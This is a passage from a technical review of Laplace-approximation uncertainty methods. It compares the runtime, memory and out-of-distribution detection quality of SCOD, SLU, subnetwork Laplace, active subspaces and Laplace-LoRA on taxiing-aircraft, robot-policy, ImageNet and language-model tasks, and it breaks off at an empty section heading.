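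where the sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries.

The first term is the squared length of the gradients. The second subtracts the part that lies along directions the training data have determined. Suppose a network has one output and two weights, with ε = 1 and M = 1,000, and only the first weight direction has a large eigenvalue, λ = 1. The factor in brackets is then 0.999. An input with gradient (5, 0) scores 25 − 24.975 = 0.025, because it depends only on the weight the data determined. An input with gradient (3, 4) scores 25 − 8.99 = 16.01.

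The formula would be exact with all the eigenvectors, but there are too many to store. Sharma and colleagues report 30,000 training images for TaxiNet in their appendix (50,000 in the main text). With two outputs per image, F̄ could have 60,000 relevant eigenvectors, which would take up 2.7 terabytes. The researchers kept seven, which take up about 313 MB, seven times as much as the network's weights.

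Dropping the remaining eigenvectors is reasonable because the eigenvalues fall off quickly. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) found a roughly exponential decay in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, which develops the low-rank approach further for larger networks. The case for a small k is mainly empirical, because the error bound that Sharma and colleagues prove adds up contributions from all the discarded eigenvectors and is uninformative unless their eigenvalues are extremely small.

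Dropping eigenvectors can only raise the score, because it removes terms that the formula would subtract. Sharma and colleagues consider this an advantage in safety-critical settings, where a false alarm is better than a missed detection. An engineer would set the alarm threshold using the scores of familiar inputs, which would cancel out any general increase. However, the scores of familiar inputs probably rise more than those of unfamiliar ones, because the dropped eigenvectors come from the training data, and this makes the two groups harder to separate.

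### Finding the eigenvectors in one pass over the data

Sketching finds the top eigenvectors without storing F̄. Multiplying F̄ by a random vector scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the product points mostly along the top eigenvectors. A few dozen such products, called a sketch, are enough to recover the top k eigenvectors approximately.

The sketch of an average is the average of the sketches, so the program can process one training example at a time:

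1. Run the network forward on the example, then backward once per output, to get B(x).
2. Multiply the random vectors by B(x) and the result by B(x)ᵀ, which never creates a matrix with P × P entries.
3. Add the result to a running total and discard B(x).

After one pass through the data, a small calculation extracts the eigenvectors from the total. The recommended minimum from theory is 6k + 4 random vectors for k eigenvectors, or 46 for the seven used on TaxiNet. Processing all 30,000 images took less than 30 minutes.

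Local ensembles, an earlier method by Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, use a closely related score. They also measure the part of the gradient outside the top eigenvectors, but remove those directions completely instead of weighting them by eigenvalue. They compute the eigenvectors of the exact Hessian with the Lanczos algorithm, which multiplies the Hessian by a new vector at every step. Each exact multiplication needs a pass over the whole training set, so for large datasets Sharma and colleagues estimated the products from random batches.

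### Runtime against AUROC

For each new input, SCOD needs one forward pass, d backward passes and one projection onto the stored eigenvectors. On TaxiNet, the projection takes about 157 million multiplications, compared with roughly 2.8 billion for a forward pass. With two backward passes, the total computation should equal a little over five forward passes.

The table gives the time per input and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs in four of the six tests. The digit classifiers are two small networks that are nearly identical except for their outputs. One distinguishes 0 from 1, and the other distinguishes the digits 0 to 4. The last column is for a DenseNet-121 trained on five classes of CIFAR-10. "Last layers" means that SCOD treats only the final part of the network as uncertain.

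| Method | TaxiNet, 2 outputs | Digits, 1 output | Digits, 5 outputs | CIFAR-10, 5 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 2.1 ms, 0.500 | 0.5 ms, 0.972 | 0.4 ms, 0.958 | 10.9 ms, 0.922 |
| SCOD, last layers | 7.3 ms, 1.000 | 1.2 ms, 0.985 | 4.3 ms, 0.964 | 56.7 ms, 0.932 |
| SCOD, whole network | 18.1 ms, 0.995 | 1.7 ms, 0.983 | 6.1 ms, 0.963 | 140.6 ms, 0.908 |
| Local ensembles | 13.9 ms, 0.842 | 3.1 ms, 0.974 | 6.3 ms, 0.957 | 152.2 ms, 0.919 |
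| Deep ensemble of five | 30.8 ms, 1.000 | 3.3 ms, 0.982 | 3.2 ms, 0.965 | not tested |
| Sampled KFAC Laplace | 106.8 ms, 0.994 | 9.6 ms, 0.972 | 9.6 ms, 0.957 | 840.2 ms, 0.920 |

For the digit classifiers, going from one output to five raised SCOD's runtime from 1.7 to 6.1 milliseconds, or about 1.1 milliseconds per extra output, while the deep ensemble's runtime barely changed. At that rate, the ensemble is faster for three or more outputs. For networks with many outputs, Sharma and colleagues suggest estimating F(x) by sampling labels from the predicted distribution and running one backward pass per sample. This limits the number of passes but adds noise, particularly when the network is so confident that nearly every sample gives the same label.

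The times in milliseconds are easier to trust than their ratios to the plain network's time, which may be too low. On TaxiNet, the ensemble of five took 14 times as long as the plain network, when it should have taken about five times as long. A GPU works in the background, so a timer can stop before the network has finished, and the plain baseline on TaxiNet returns the same score whatever the network outputs. SCOD took about 8.5 times as long as the plain network, but only about three times as long as one ensemble member.

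Sampled KFAC Laplace was the slowest method in every test. The appendix mentions 30 samples, but it is unclear whether this means 30 runs of the network per input. On all three classifiers, its AUROC was within 0.002 of the plain output's. Sharma and colleagues needed strong regularisation to keep the sampled classifiers accurate, which shrank the Gaussian towards the trained weights. This probably made the sampled networks nearly the same, so averaging them would reproduce the plain output at many times the runtime.

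A method is on the Pareto frontier of runtime and AUROC if no other method is both faster and has a higher AUROC. Among methods that work on an already trained network, the last-layers version of SCOD is on this frontier in all six tests. The whole-network version is on it in only one test, where a small network that rates red wines is given white wines as unfamiliar inputs. In the other five, the last-layers version is faster and has a higher AUROC, though the AUROC difference is tiny on the digit classifiers.

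A method on the frontier may still not be worth its runtime. On CIFAR-10, the last-layers version of SCOD took five times as long as the plain output for a gain of 0.010 in AUROC. The plain output scored higher on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.917 compared with 0.905), which gives more weight to false alarms among the highest scores. SCOD is more useful for regression, where the network's plain output includes no measure of confidence. For example, with a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten 2, the last-layers version scored 0.952 and the deep ensemble 0.788.

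Local ensembles did surprisingly badly in regression, given how similar their uncertainty score is to SCOD's. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the random batches used to find the eigenvectors caused this. That could explain the 0.842 on TaxiNet, but not the 0.677 on the rotation task, where both methods used the full dataset and the same number of eigenvectors and whole-network SCOD reached 0.909. The exact Hessian may be less informative than the Fisher matrix in this case.

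A network can be right about an unfamiliar image, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether SCOD could detect TaxiNet's large errors on clear-day images taken from morning to afternoon. SCOD again did about as well as the deep ensemble and better than the other methods that can be applied to already trained networks. This result is stronger evidence that SCOD could serve as a safety monitor than its ability to recognise evening images.

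### More eigenvectors or fewer layers

Sharma and colleagues varied k from 1 to about 400 on the rotation task. AUROC rose with k, but with diminishing returns. The size of the sketch hardly mattered as long as it met the recommended minimum. Since storage and projection time grow in proportion to k, there is little reason to use many more than the first few dozen eigenvectors on a network this small.

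Restricting SCOD to the last layers (the final 15% for TaxiNet and CIFAR-10) shortens the backward passes. Unlike last-layer Laplace, this version still needs backward passes because it includes at least one convolutional layer. It also allows more eigenvectors, with 20 instead of seven on TaxiNet and 30 instead of 12 on CIFAR-10. The higher rank may therefore explain part of the better detection.

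Another experiment on the CIFAR-10 network kept the rank fixed and varied only the share of layers. The best share depended on which unfamiliar images were tested. For the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of the sketch, the final linear layer alone worked best, probably because the network had already learned to recognise those classes. For house numbers and small photographs from ImageNet, an intermediate share worked best. Sharma and colleagues suggest that early layers detect generic patterns found in almost any image, so their curvature helps little in detecting unfamiliar ones.

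Late layers do not have this advantage in every kind of network. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a Laplace approximation over the final layer alone can underestimate uncertainty that arises in deeper features. An engineer should test several portions of the network on realistic unfamiliar data before choosing which to include in the approximation.

### Robot policies since 2025

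Many recent robots use vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of movements. SmolVLA, a small policy of this kind, outputs 50 actions of seven numbers each, for a total of 350 numbers. It starts from random noise and refines the whole sequence over ten steps.

Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, applied last-layer Laplace to such policies. The last layer needs no backward passes for its weights, but an error in one refinement step affects the next. Their method CoMP-EKF tracks this with one backward pass per number in the plan at every step. On an A100 GPU, it took 2.1 seconds per decision for a policy with 70 numbers and 11.0 seconds for SmolVLA. A second version, CoMP-UKF, instead runs 701 slightly altered plans through the network as a batch. It took 3.4 seconds on SmolVLA and detected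 failures better than CoMP-EKF. The fastest of the seven methods they timed took half a second, and they call real-time uncertainty for robot policies an open problem.

Other researchers avoid curvature. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) measures how much separately trained policies disagree during the refinement. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's internal features with those of its training demonstrations. The faster version of this second method scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes of GPU time, while disagreement between two policies took 38.8 minutes. Both ranked tasks by difficulty about as well as counting the training demonstrations for each task did. Within a task, neither was much better than chance at predicting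 failures, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.55.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, change the weights in random directions, without using the training data to choose them. Comparing the original policy with one altered copy detected failures in simulation with an average AUROC of 0.852. Using four copies raised this only to 0.866, so most of the benefit came from the first extra run. They did not compare random directions with curvature-based ones, so it is unclear whether curvature would improve detection enough to justify computing it.

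### Meeting a hard deadline

A hard deadline is a time after which an answer is useless, for instance because the controller has already acted. The deadline depends on the hazard as well as the camera. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second with its heading off by 10 degrees. It drifts sideways at 1.7 metres per second, so it takes 4.6 seconds to move 8 metres from the centreline. Even a monitor that takes 107 milliseconds per frame could raise an alarm in time, although it could check at most every fourth frame from a camera that takes 30 images per second. The monitor in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) also skips steps, running only on every third step of a robot's control loop.

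Even a monitor's slowest answers have to meet the deadline, and the average response time is a poor guide to them. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports the times for 125 trials of a robot's hazard detector. The average was 6.0 seconds, but 16% of trials took longer than 14 seconds, and the slowest took 25.2 seconds. A system that allowed 8 seconds for detection, based on the average, would have received many warnings too late.

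Percentiles are more informative but still leave out the slowest cases. *FreshVLA* (2026) reports a median of 87 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 89 for one version of a robot policy. One call in 20, or 30 a minute at ten calls per second, takes longer than 89 milliseconds, and the published figures do not show how much longer.

Later runs may take longer than the slowest measured time. If n independent trials all meet the deadline, the true rate of late answers could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 2.4% for 125 trials. Showing that fewer than one answer in a million is late would take about three million trials with no late answers. The trials would also have to match the conditions of use, because a processor that slows down when it overheats may never do so in a short test.

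SCOD performs the same number of passes for every image, so crowded scenes should not slow it down as they did the 3D detector's linearised Laplace. The remaining variation in its runtime comes from the hardware and the other programs running on it. Sharma and colleagues report an average of 18.07 milliseconds on TaxiNet, with a margin of 0.02, but no maximum, so their measurements do not show that SCOD meets a hard deadline.

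Engineers therefore need to leave room for delays. The failure monitor in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes 29.7 milliseconds per frame, which the paper describes as comfortably fast enough for a 30-frame-per-second loop. The loop allows 33.3 milliseconds per frame, so a delay of more than 3.6 milliseconds would make the answer late. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), the image-processing part of a robot policy alone took 9.2 milliseconds on one task, with a standard deviation of 4.2 milliseconds. Those measurements exclude the first prediction of each run, which is often the slowest because the software is still setting up.

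*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the model's latency as well as its inputs and outputs. A system can then treat a missing score as an alarm and switch to a safe fallback, such as stopping the aircraft. This protects against late scores, but every delay causes a false alarm. At 30 frames per second, one late score in a thousand would stop the aircraft almost twice a minute.

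## ImageNet classifiers: the memory cost of a thousand outputs

ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With that many outputs, a Laplace approximation can run out of memory before its speed becomes a concern. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet but had to give up linearised prediction for Laplace. The Jacobian would have taken about 450 GB of GPU memory, even though they treated only the last layer as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method needed almost no extra time or memory.

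A better implementation would need only a few kilobytes per image. When all the weights are uncertain, however, the Jacobian holds about 100 GB of distinct numbers per image, and researchers have tried several ways to avoid computing or storing all of them.

### Where the 450 GB comes from

The classifier was a ResNet-50, which turns each photograph into 2,048 features and then into 1,000 logits. Its last layer has 2.05 million parameters, including biases. The Jacobian of the 1,000 logits with respect to these parameters has 2.05 billion entries per image, or 8.2 GB at four bytes each. The table compares this with the other networks in the benchmark and those discussed later in this section.

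| Network | Outputs | Uncertain weights | Dense Jacobian for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, last layer | 10 | 6,410 | 0.26 MB |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, last layer | 1,000 | 2.05 million | 8.2 GB |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all layers | 1,000 | 25.6 million | 102 GB |
| Swin transformer on ImageNet, all layers | 1,000 | 196.5 million | 786 GB |

Each extra class adds a row and a set of columns to the last-layer Jacobian, so its size grows with the square of the number of classes. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 makes it 10,000 times larger, and ResNet-50's longer feature vector triples that. Mucsányi and colleagues could use linearised prediction on CIFAR-10.

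At 8.2 GB per image, 450 GB is enough for about 55 images. The only batch size the paper reports is 128, for training, and a batch that large would need more than a terabyte. Prediction may have used smaller batches, or the software may have held several copies of the Jacobian for fewer images. Most of the tests ran on RTX 2080 Ti cards, which have 11 GB of memory, so a single image would have taken up about three quarters of a card's memory.

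### Why the last layer needs only kilobytes

As on CIFAR-10, each row of the last-layer Jacobian is a copy of the feature vector padded with zeros. At most 2,049 of the 2.05 million entries in a row are nonzero, and the 8.2 GB matrix can be rebuilt from the 8 KB feature vector.

With KFAC, the covariance of the logits is a single number q times a fixed matrix U, as it was for CIFAR-10. Computing q for ResNet-50 takes 4.2 million multiplications, about 0.1% of a forward pass, and the two inverse KFAC matrices take up 21 MB. Storing the full covariance of the 1,000 logits would take only 4 MB per image. The software probably filled in the whole Jacobian, including the zeros, so that one routine could handle every kind of layer. The last layer's curvature matrix, however, would take up 17 TB without KFAC or a similar approximation.

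Mucsányi and colleagues avoided the Jacobian by sampling sets of last-layer weights and computing the logits with each set. The logits are linear in these weights, so the sampled logits follow the same Gaussian that the linearised formula describes, but sampling adds random error and takes longer. With 1,000 samples, the benchmark's default, applying all the sampled weights to one feature vector takes about 2 billion multiplications, about half as many as a forward pass. Drawing the logits directly from their Gaussian takes about 2,000 times less work per sample if the program prepares the random vectors in advance.

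### Measured times and quality on ImageNet

The table gives the benchmark's average times for one batch of ImageNet images.

| Method | Seconds per batch | Relative to the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.061 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 1.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace, sampled | 0.393 | 6.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.482 | 7.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.541 | 25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.118 | 35 |
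| SWAG | 2.873 | 47 |

Small differences between these times are noise, since temperature scaling only divides the logits by a constant, which cannot add 25% to the running time. The Laplace time is also hard to interpret because, according to the appendix, the times for methods applied after training include their construction. On CIFAR-10, where Laplace used linearised prediction, it took only 1.06 times as long as the plain network. The appendix text and the table captions give different datasets for each set of times. The captions must be right, because one set includes a method that the researchers left out on ImageNet.

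The Mahalanobis score is far slower here than in the earlier cases, where it took between 1.02 and about 4.6 forward passes. For each layer it uses, this version first alters the image slightly to make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate. Each alteration requires a backward pass and another forward pass.

Laplace was about as good as the plain network at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. It greatly improved calibration, but so did temperature scaling. To test how well the methods detect unfamiliar inputs, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with artificially corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis score did best at the corruption strength it had been trained on, but ensembles did better at the next level.

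CIFAR-10 results predicted ImageNet results poorly. Across methods, AUROC for detecting corrupted images had a rank correlation of only 0.37 between the two datasets. The detection results for last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for larger classifiers.

### When all the weights are uncertain

A weight in an early layer can affect every logit, so most of the zeros in the Jacobian disappear when every weight in the network is treated as uncertain. Early weights affect the logits only through the 2,048 features, which would allow a shortcut if there were fewer features than classes. But ResNet-50 has about twice as many features as classes, and its Jacobian contains 1,000 different rows of 25.6 million numbers each.

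The program doesn't have to hold all the rows at once. It can compute one 102 MB row, use it to find the variance of one logit, and discard it before computing the next. This fits on an ordinary GPU but doesn't save time, because each image still requires 1,000 backward passes, equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes.

### Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty

The curvature also takes up memory. Miani and colleagues developed Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty (SLU) to store more of the curvature in the same space. SLU approximates the local ensembles score, which measures how much of the output gradients lies outside the span of the curvature matrix's top k eigenvectors.

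SLU shortens every eigenvector from P numbers to s with a fixed random projection. The program flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a Fourier transform to spread the information over the whole vector, and keeps s entries at random. The score depends only on lengths and angles, which the projection nearly preserves if s is large enough.

The program also has to find the eigenvectors without storing them at full length. The Lanczos algorithm repeatedly multiplies the curvature matrix by its latest vector and removes any overlap with the previous two. In exact arithmetic, this would make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but rounding errors prevent that and cause the algorithm to find some eigenvectors several times. The usual remedy is to remove each new vector's overlap with all the earlier ones, which requires storing them all.

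SLU instead projects each vector to a shorter one as soon as Lanczos produces it and discards the original. At the end, it makes the short vectors perpendicular to one another. Miani and colleagues prove that this gives nearly the same score as working with the full vectors.

The largest test used a Swin transformer with 196.5 million weights, trained on ImageNet. The method kept 30 eigenvectors and shortened each to 20 million numbers, which reduced the storage from 23.6 GB to 2.4 GB. For a given accuracy, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights but at least in proportion to the number of outputs, so ImageNet's thousand classes limit how much memory the method can save.

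### Equal memory, unequal time

For each image, SLU runs one backward pass per output, projects the resulting gradient and compares it with the k short vectors. The work after the backward passes is of order

t (P log P + s k)

for t outputs. For the Swin transformer, this comes to about 6 billion operations per output, ignoring constant factors. Comparing the full gradient with 30 full eigenvectors would take about the same number, so the projection saves memory but no time. SLU can at least process one output at a time. The SCOD code builds the whole Jacobian, so Miani and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet.

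Each method in the comparison had the same memory budget, about three times the memory of the network's weights. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Diagonal Laplace needs only one number per weight.

| Training data and number of weights | Unfamiliar inputs | SLU | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 15,910 | clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
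| Clothing, 44,426 | handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 272,378 | house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Faces, 3.9 million | food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, 196.5 million | average of eight withheld classes | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | not tested |

SLU usually beats low-rank Laplace because it can store more eigenvectors in the same memory. On ImageNet, SLU stored 30 and low-rank Laplace stored three. On the faces, SLU's stored vectors took only about a quarter of the memory of the weights, well below the limit. The limit leaves out the random projection, which by the researchers' accounting takes as many numbers as the network has weights. This omission is minor because most of those numbers are signs, which need only one bit each.

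Comparing methods at equal memory favours SLU because it ignores speed. For a ten-class network, SLU takes the equivalent of about 21 forward passes, while an ensemble of three takes three. Miani and colleagues also tested an ensemble of ten under a larger memory limit, which needs about half as much computation as SLU. It was better than SLU at telling digits from clothing (0.99 to 0.95) but much worse on house numbers (0.45 to 0.76).

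That last result is odd, because an ensemble of five reached 0.954 on house numbers in Daxberger and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different networks and may also have scored uncertainty differently. Miani and colleagues define uncertainty as the variance of the network's outputs, which can rank images quite differently from the averaged softmax confidence.

The SLU experiments omit softmax confidence because it does not apply to every task tested, which makes it hard to judge whether SLU is worth its backward passes on ImageNet. The average AUROC of 0.62 is weak in any case. It excludes two withheld classes on which every method scored below 0.5, and it comes from a single trained network.

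Miani and colleagues report only one running time, about three days on an H100 GPU to reproduce the results for the three smallest networks, including training. They give no time per image, but for ImageNet the 1,000 backward passes suggest that SLU would be far slower than an ensemble.

The program could estimate a single score with fewer backward passes. It could give each logit a random sign, add up the signed logits and run one backward pass on the sum. When it squares the gradient, the cross terms between different logits cancel on average, so the expected score is the same as with a separate pass for every logit. Averaging ten such passes would give a standard error of at most about 45% of the exact score. Miani and colleagues mention using a subset of the outputs as a possible way to speed up networks with many outputs, but they did not test it.

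### Other ways to reduce the work

The table lists estimates of what several approaches would need for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes. Except in the first row, the memory column counts the data that the program keeps for use on all later images. A forward-mode pass computes one exact Jacobian-vector product and takes up to three times the computation of a forward pass.

| Approach | What it reduces | Memory | Passes per image |
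|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised Laplace over all weights | nothing | 102 GB for the Jacobian of one image | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |
| SLU, 30 vectors at a tenth of their length | stored curvature | 0.3 GB | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Subnetwork Laplace, 10,000 weights | uncertain weights | 0.4 GB | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |
| Sampled linearised Laplace, 20 draws | passes per output | 2 GB | 20 forward-mode |
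| Active subspace, 3 directions | uncertain weight directions | 0.3 GB | 3 forward-mode |

Antorán and colleagues used sampled linearised Laplace for tomographic images, and MC-GLM approximates it with finite differences. Each pass covers all 1,000 logits, so the number of passes depends on the desired precision rather than on the number of classes. With 20 directions drawn in advance, the estimated variance of each logit has a standard error of about 32%.

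Gaussian process versions reduce the number of training examples involved. A linearised network with Gaussian weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between inputs, which here depends on their Jacobians. VaLLA, which Ortega, Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato introduced in 2023, replaces the training set with a small number of representative points. This makes fitting faster, but every new input still needs its Jacobian. Their later fixed-mean Gaussian process, FMGP, keeps the trained network's prediction as the mean and learns the variance with a separate similarity function. It avoids the Jacobian and its thousand backward passes, but its variances no longer come from the curvature of the training loss.

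### Choosing which weights to keep

Subnetwork Laplace treats only a small set of weights as uncertain. If that set has 10,000 weights, the Jacobian shrinks from 102 GB to 40 MB per image. Computing it by backpropagation still takes 1,000 backward passes, one per output. If the set has fewer weights than the network has outputs, it is faster to use forward-mode differentiation, which takes one pass per weight.

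Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that subnetwork Laplace underestimates the full approximation's average output variance, whichever weights it includes. The gap shrinks as more weights are included.

Raha and colleagues also keep the weights with the largest average squared gradients, whereas the usual rule keeps those with the largest variances, which are the ones with the lowest curvature. They object that a weight may have low curvature because it hardly affects the output. Under their assumptions, their selection comes as close to the full Laplace variance as any set of the same size can, and the usual selection does worst.

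The proof's assumptions are restrictive. All weights must interact in the same way, apart from differences in their individual strengths, and k³ log P must be much smaller than the number of training examples, where k is the number of weights kept. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two are already equal at k = 42. The experiments kept up to 10,000 weights, so they support the rule in a range that the proof does not cover.

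In those experiments, the new rule matched the full Laplace variance more closely than the existing one on song data and on CIFAR-10 images. Raha and colleagues also tested a task in which a program repeatedly chooses among five options. One option gives a reward of 50 instead of 1 in about a tenth of the rounds, so the program has to try options it is uncertain about. The program kept 500 of 11,001 weights. Over 16,000 rounds, it missed out on about 8,200 in total reward with the new rule, 33,800 with the existing rule, and 43,300 without any uncertainty estimate.

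The largest network in these tests had 1.7 million weights and a single output. With ten outputs, the comparison with full Laplace already strained the memory of an 80 GB GPU, so the researchers had to use a network with 467,000 weights and estimate its curvature from only 500 training images.

A set of weights that works well on familiar data may be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier two-weight example, the output variance was 0.05 for the familiar input and about 4 for the unfamiliar one. The new rule would keep only the first weight, because it has the larger gradients on the training data. The variance would then fall only to 0.04 for the familiar input, but to 0.0001 for the unfamiliar one. Raha and colleagues allow the gradients to come from other data, which could help if realistic unfamiliar examples are available. The rule also did well on their decision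 task, which rewards uncertainty about rarely seen situations, so the problem may often be mild.

### A few directions instead of millions of weights

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, let the weights vary only along a few combinations of all the weights. These are the top eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, which they call an active subspace. The variance along eigenvector j is

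σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²),

where λ_j is the curvature of the average training loss in that direction, σ₀² is the prior variance and β sets how strongly the data count. With three directions, three forward-mode passes give the linearised covariance of any number of outputs. The method can also sample weights within the subspace and run the ordinary network with each sample.

In the standard Laplace approximation, β is proportional to the number of training examples. With a large dataset, the variance along the top eigenvectors is therefore close to zero, and a few eigenvectors cannot account for the prediction errors. Edeling and Coveney remove the number of examples from β, which makes the variances much larger. They then add eigenvectors until the 90% prediction intervals contain at least 90% of the held-out data.

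For a noisy curve with 50 training points, this took two directions with the new scaling and 31 with the standard one. With 1,000 points, it took two and 43. On a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, three directions were enough with the new scaling, while even 50 with the standard scaling covered only about 60% of the held-out data.

The wider variances can worsen the output of a network that generates text. Edeling and Coveney tested a model with 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas one symbol at a time. The original model produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. Sampling its weights with the new scaling reduced this to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. The standard scaling left the number almost unchanged.

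Under the new scaling, adding more examples does not by itself make the model more certain. The prediction intervals can still be useful because the researchers check them against held-out data, but that check covers only inputs similar to the training data.

SLU discards the top curvature directions and measures the gradient that remains, while active subspaces keep only the top directions. If the output for an unfamiliar input depends mainly on weights that the training data left undetermined, the input can therefore have a high SLU score but almost no variance in an active subspace. Three forward-mode passes would be fast enough for many ImageNet applications, but an engineer who wants to detect unfamiliar photographs should first test whether the variance along those three directions increases for them.

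## Fine-tuned language models: sampling from a Laplace posterior and ways to avoid it

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions has billions of weights but only a few outputs that matter. Linearised Laplace should therefore take the equivalent of a few forward passes per question, compared with about 2,000 for an ImageNet photograph. Yet some researchers write that a Laplace approximation may need hundreds or thousands of samples on such a model. Much of the confusion comes from the word "sample", which can mean either a full run of the model or a draw of a few random numbers.

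### Low-rank adapters

Retraining all the weights of a large language model for a new task takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. The layer then computes

h = W₀a + BAa,

where a is its input. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as before.

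Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied a Laplace approximation to the adapters of Llama 2 7B and called the method Laplace-LoRA. The adapters have about 6 million weights, and the 7 billion base weights stay fixed. The approximation covers only the adapters for two reasons. First, each of the two KFAC factors for a square weight matrix is as large as the matrix, so the curvature of the whole model would need about twice as much memory as the model. Second, pre-trained models are reasonably well calibrated but often become overconfident when fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, and here fine-tuning changed only the adapters. However, this choice leaves out any uncertainty about what the base model learned.

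Ordinary KFAC is too large even for the adapters. Matrix A takes 4,096 inputs, so its input factor has as many entries as W₀. Yang and colleagues avoid building the full factor by keeping only about ten of its directions and updating them one example at a time.

The offline work takes little time. Fine-tuning took between 2.3 and 4.7 hours on each of six question sets. Computing the curvature ten times during training added 2% to 14% to that time, so computing it once would add about 1% or less. Peak memory rose by 1% to 4%. These measurements don't include prediction.

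### Three costs for one answer

To answer a question with four choices, the model computes the logits for the letters A, B, C and D. Three kinds of computation can then turn uncertain weights into uncertain logits.

Linearised Laplace needs one backward pass per candidate answer. With LoRA, each backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass instead of two, because the program skips the derivatives of the fixed base weights. Including the initial forward pass, a question with four candidates therefore takes the equivalent of about five forward passes, and a true-or-false question takes about three. Since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, a program could save one backward pass by computing the gradients of those differences.

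Other methods draw random adapter weights and run the whole model once for each draw, even though less than 0.1% of the weights vary. A different adapter in the first layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so the program has to repeat the multiplications by the base weights too. The driving detector could reuse its backbone because only its heads were uncertain, but LoRA usually puts adapters throughout the network.

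Drawing logits adds almost no computation. With four candidates, 10,000 draws take about 100,000 multiplications, while running the model takes about 7 billion for every token of the question.

Yang and colleagues use gradients and then sample logits. They also tried the probit formula and the Laplace Bridge, but both did worse, possibly because these methods ignore correlations between logits.

The table shows what counts as a sample in several methods discussed below. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight in A during fine-tuning. TFB starts from a finished adapter and searches for the most random noise that barely worsens its predictions. A prompt ensemble gives the model the same question in several wordings.

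| Method | One sample is | Samples | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | a set of logits | any number | 1 forward pass, 1 backward pass per candidate |
| Monte Carlo dropout | a dropout pattern | 10 | 10 forward passes |
| BLoB and TFB | a set of adapter weights | 10 | 10 forward passes |
| Bayesian-LoRA | a set of adapter weights | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 forward passes |
| Prompt ensemble | a wording of the prompt | about 10 to 20 | about 10 to 20 forward passes |

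### Measured inference costs

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured inference speed on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using questions with two possible answers. The methods that sample weights or dropout patterns ran the full model ten times. All were much slower than a single pass, and none was significantly faster than the others. Laplace-LoRA was also slower than a single pass, as expected given its backward passes.

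Laplace-LoRA also used far more memory than any other method, especially on the larger models. Yang and colleagues reported an increase of only 1% to 4%, but the two studies used different baselines. Fine-tuning already stores each layer's intermediate values for its backward passes, so computing the curvature adds little memory. Ordinary inference discards those values, while Laplace-LoRA has to keep them, which probably explains much of the difference.

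*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that inference took 1.5 times as long as standard LoRA with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four. If the time keeps rising at this rate, ten samples would take about 6.6 times as long. *Bayesian-LoRA* and *BaLoRA* (2026) also offer the option of merging the average adapter into the base weights, which adds no inference time. The merged model makes one ordinary prediction, so it does not provide the spread between samples that an engineer may need to estimate uncertainty.

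### What the extra passes bought

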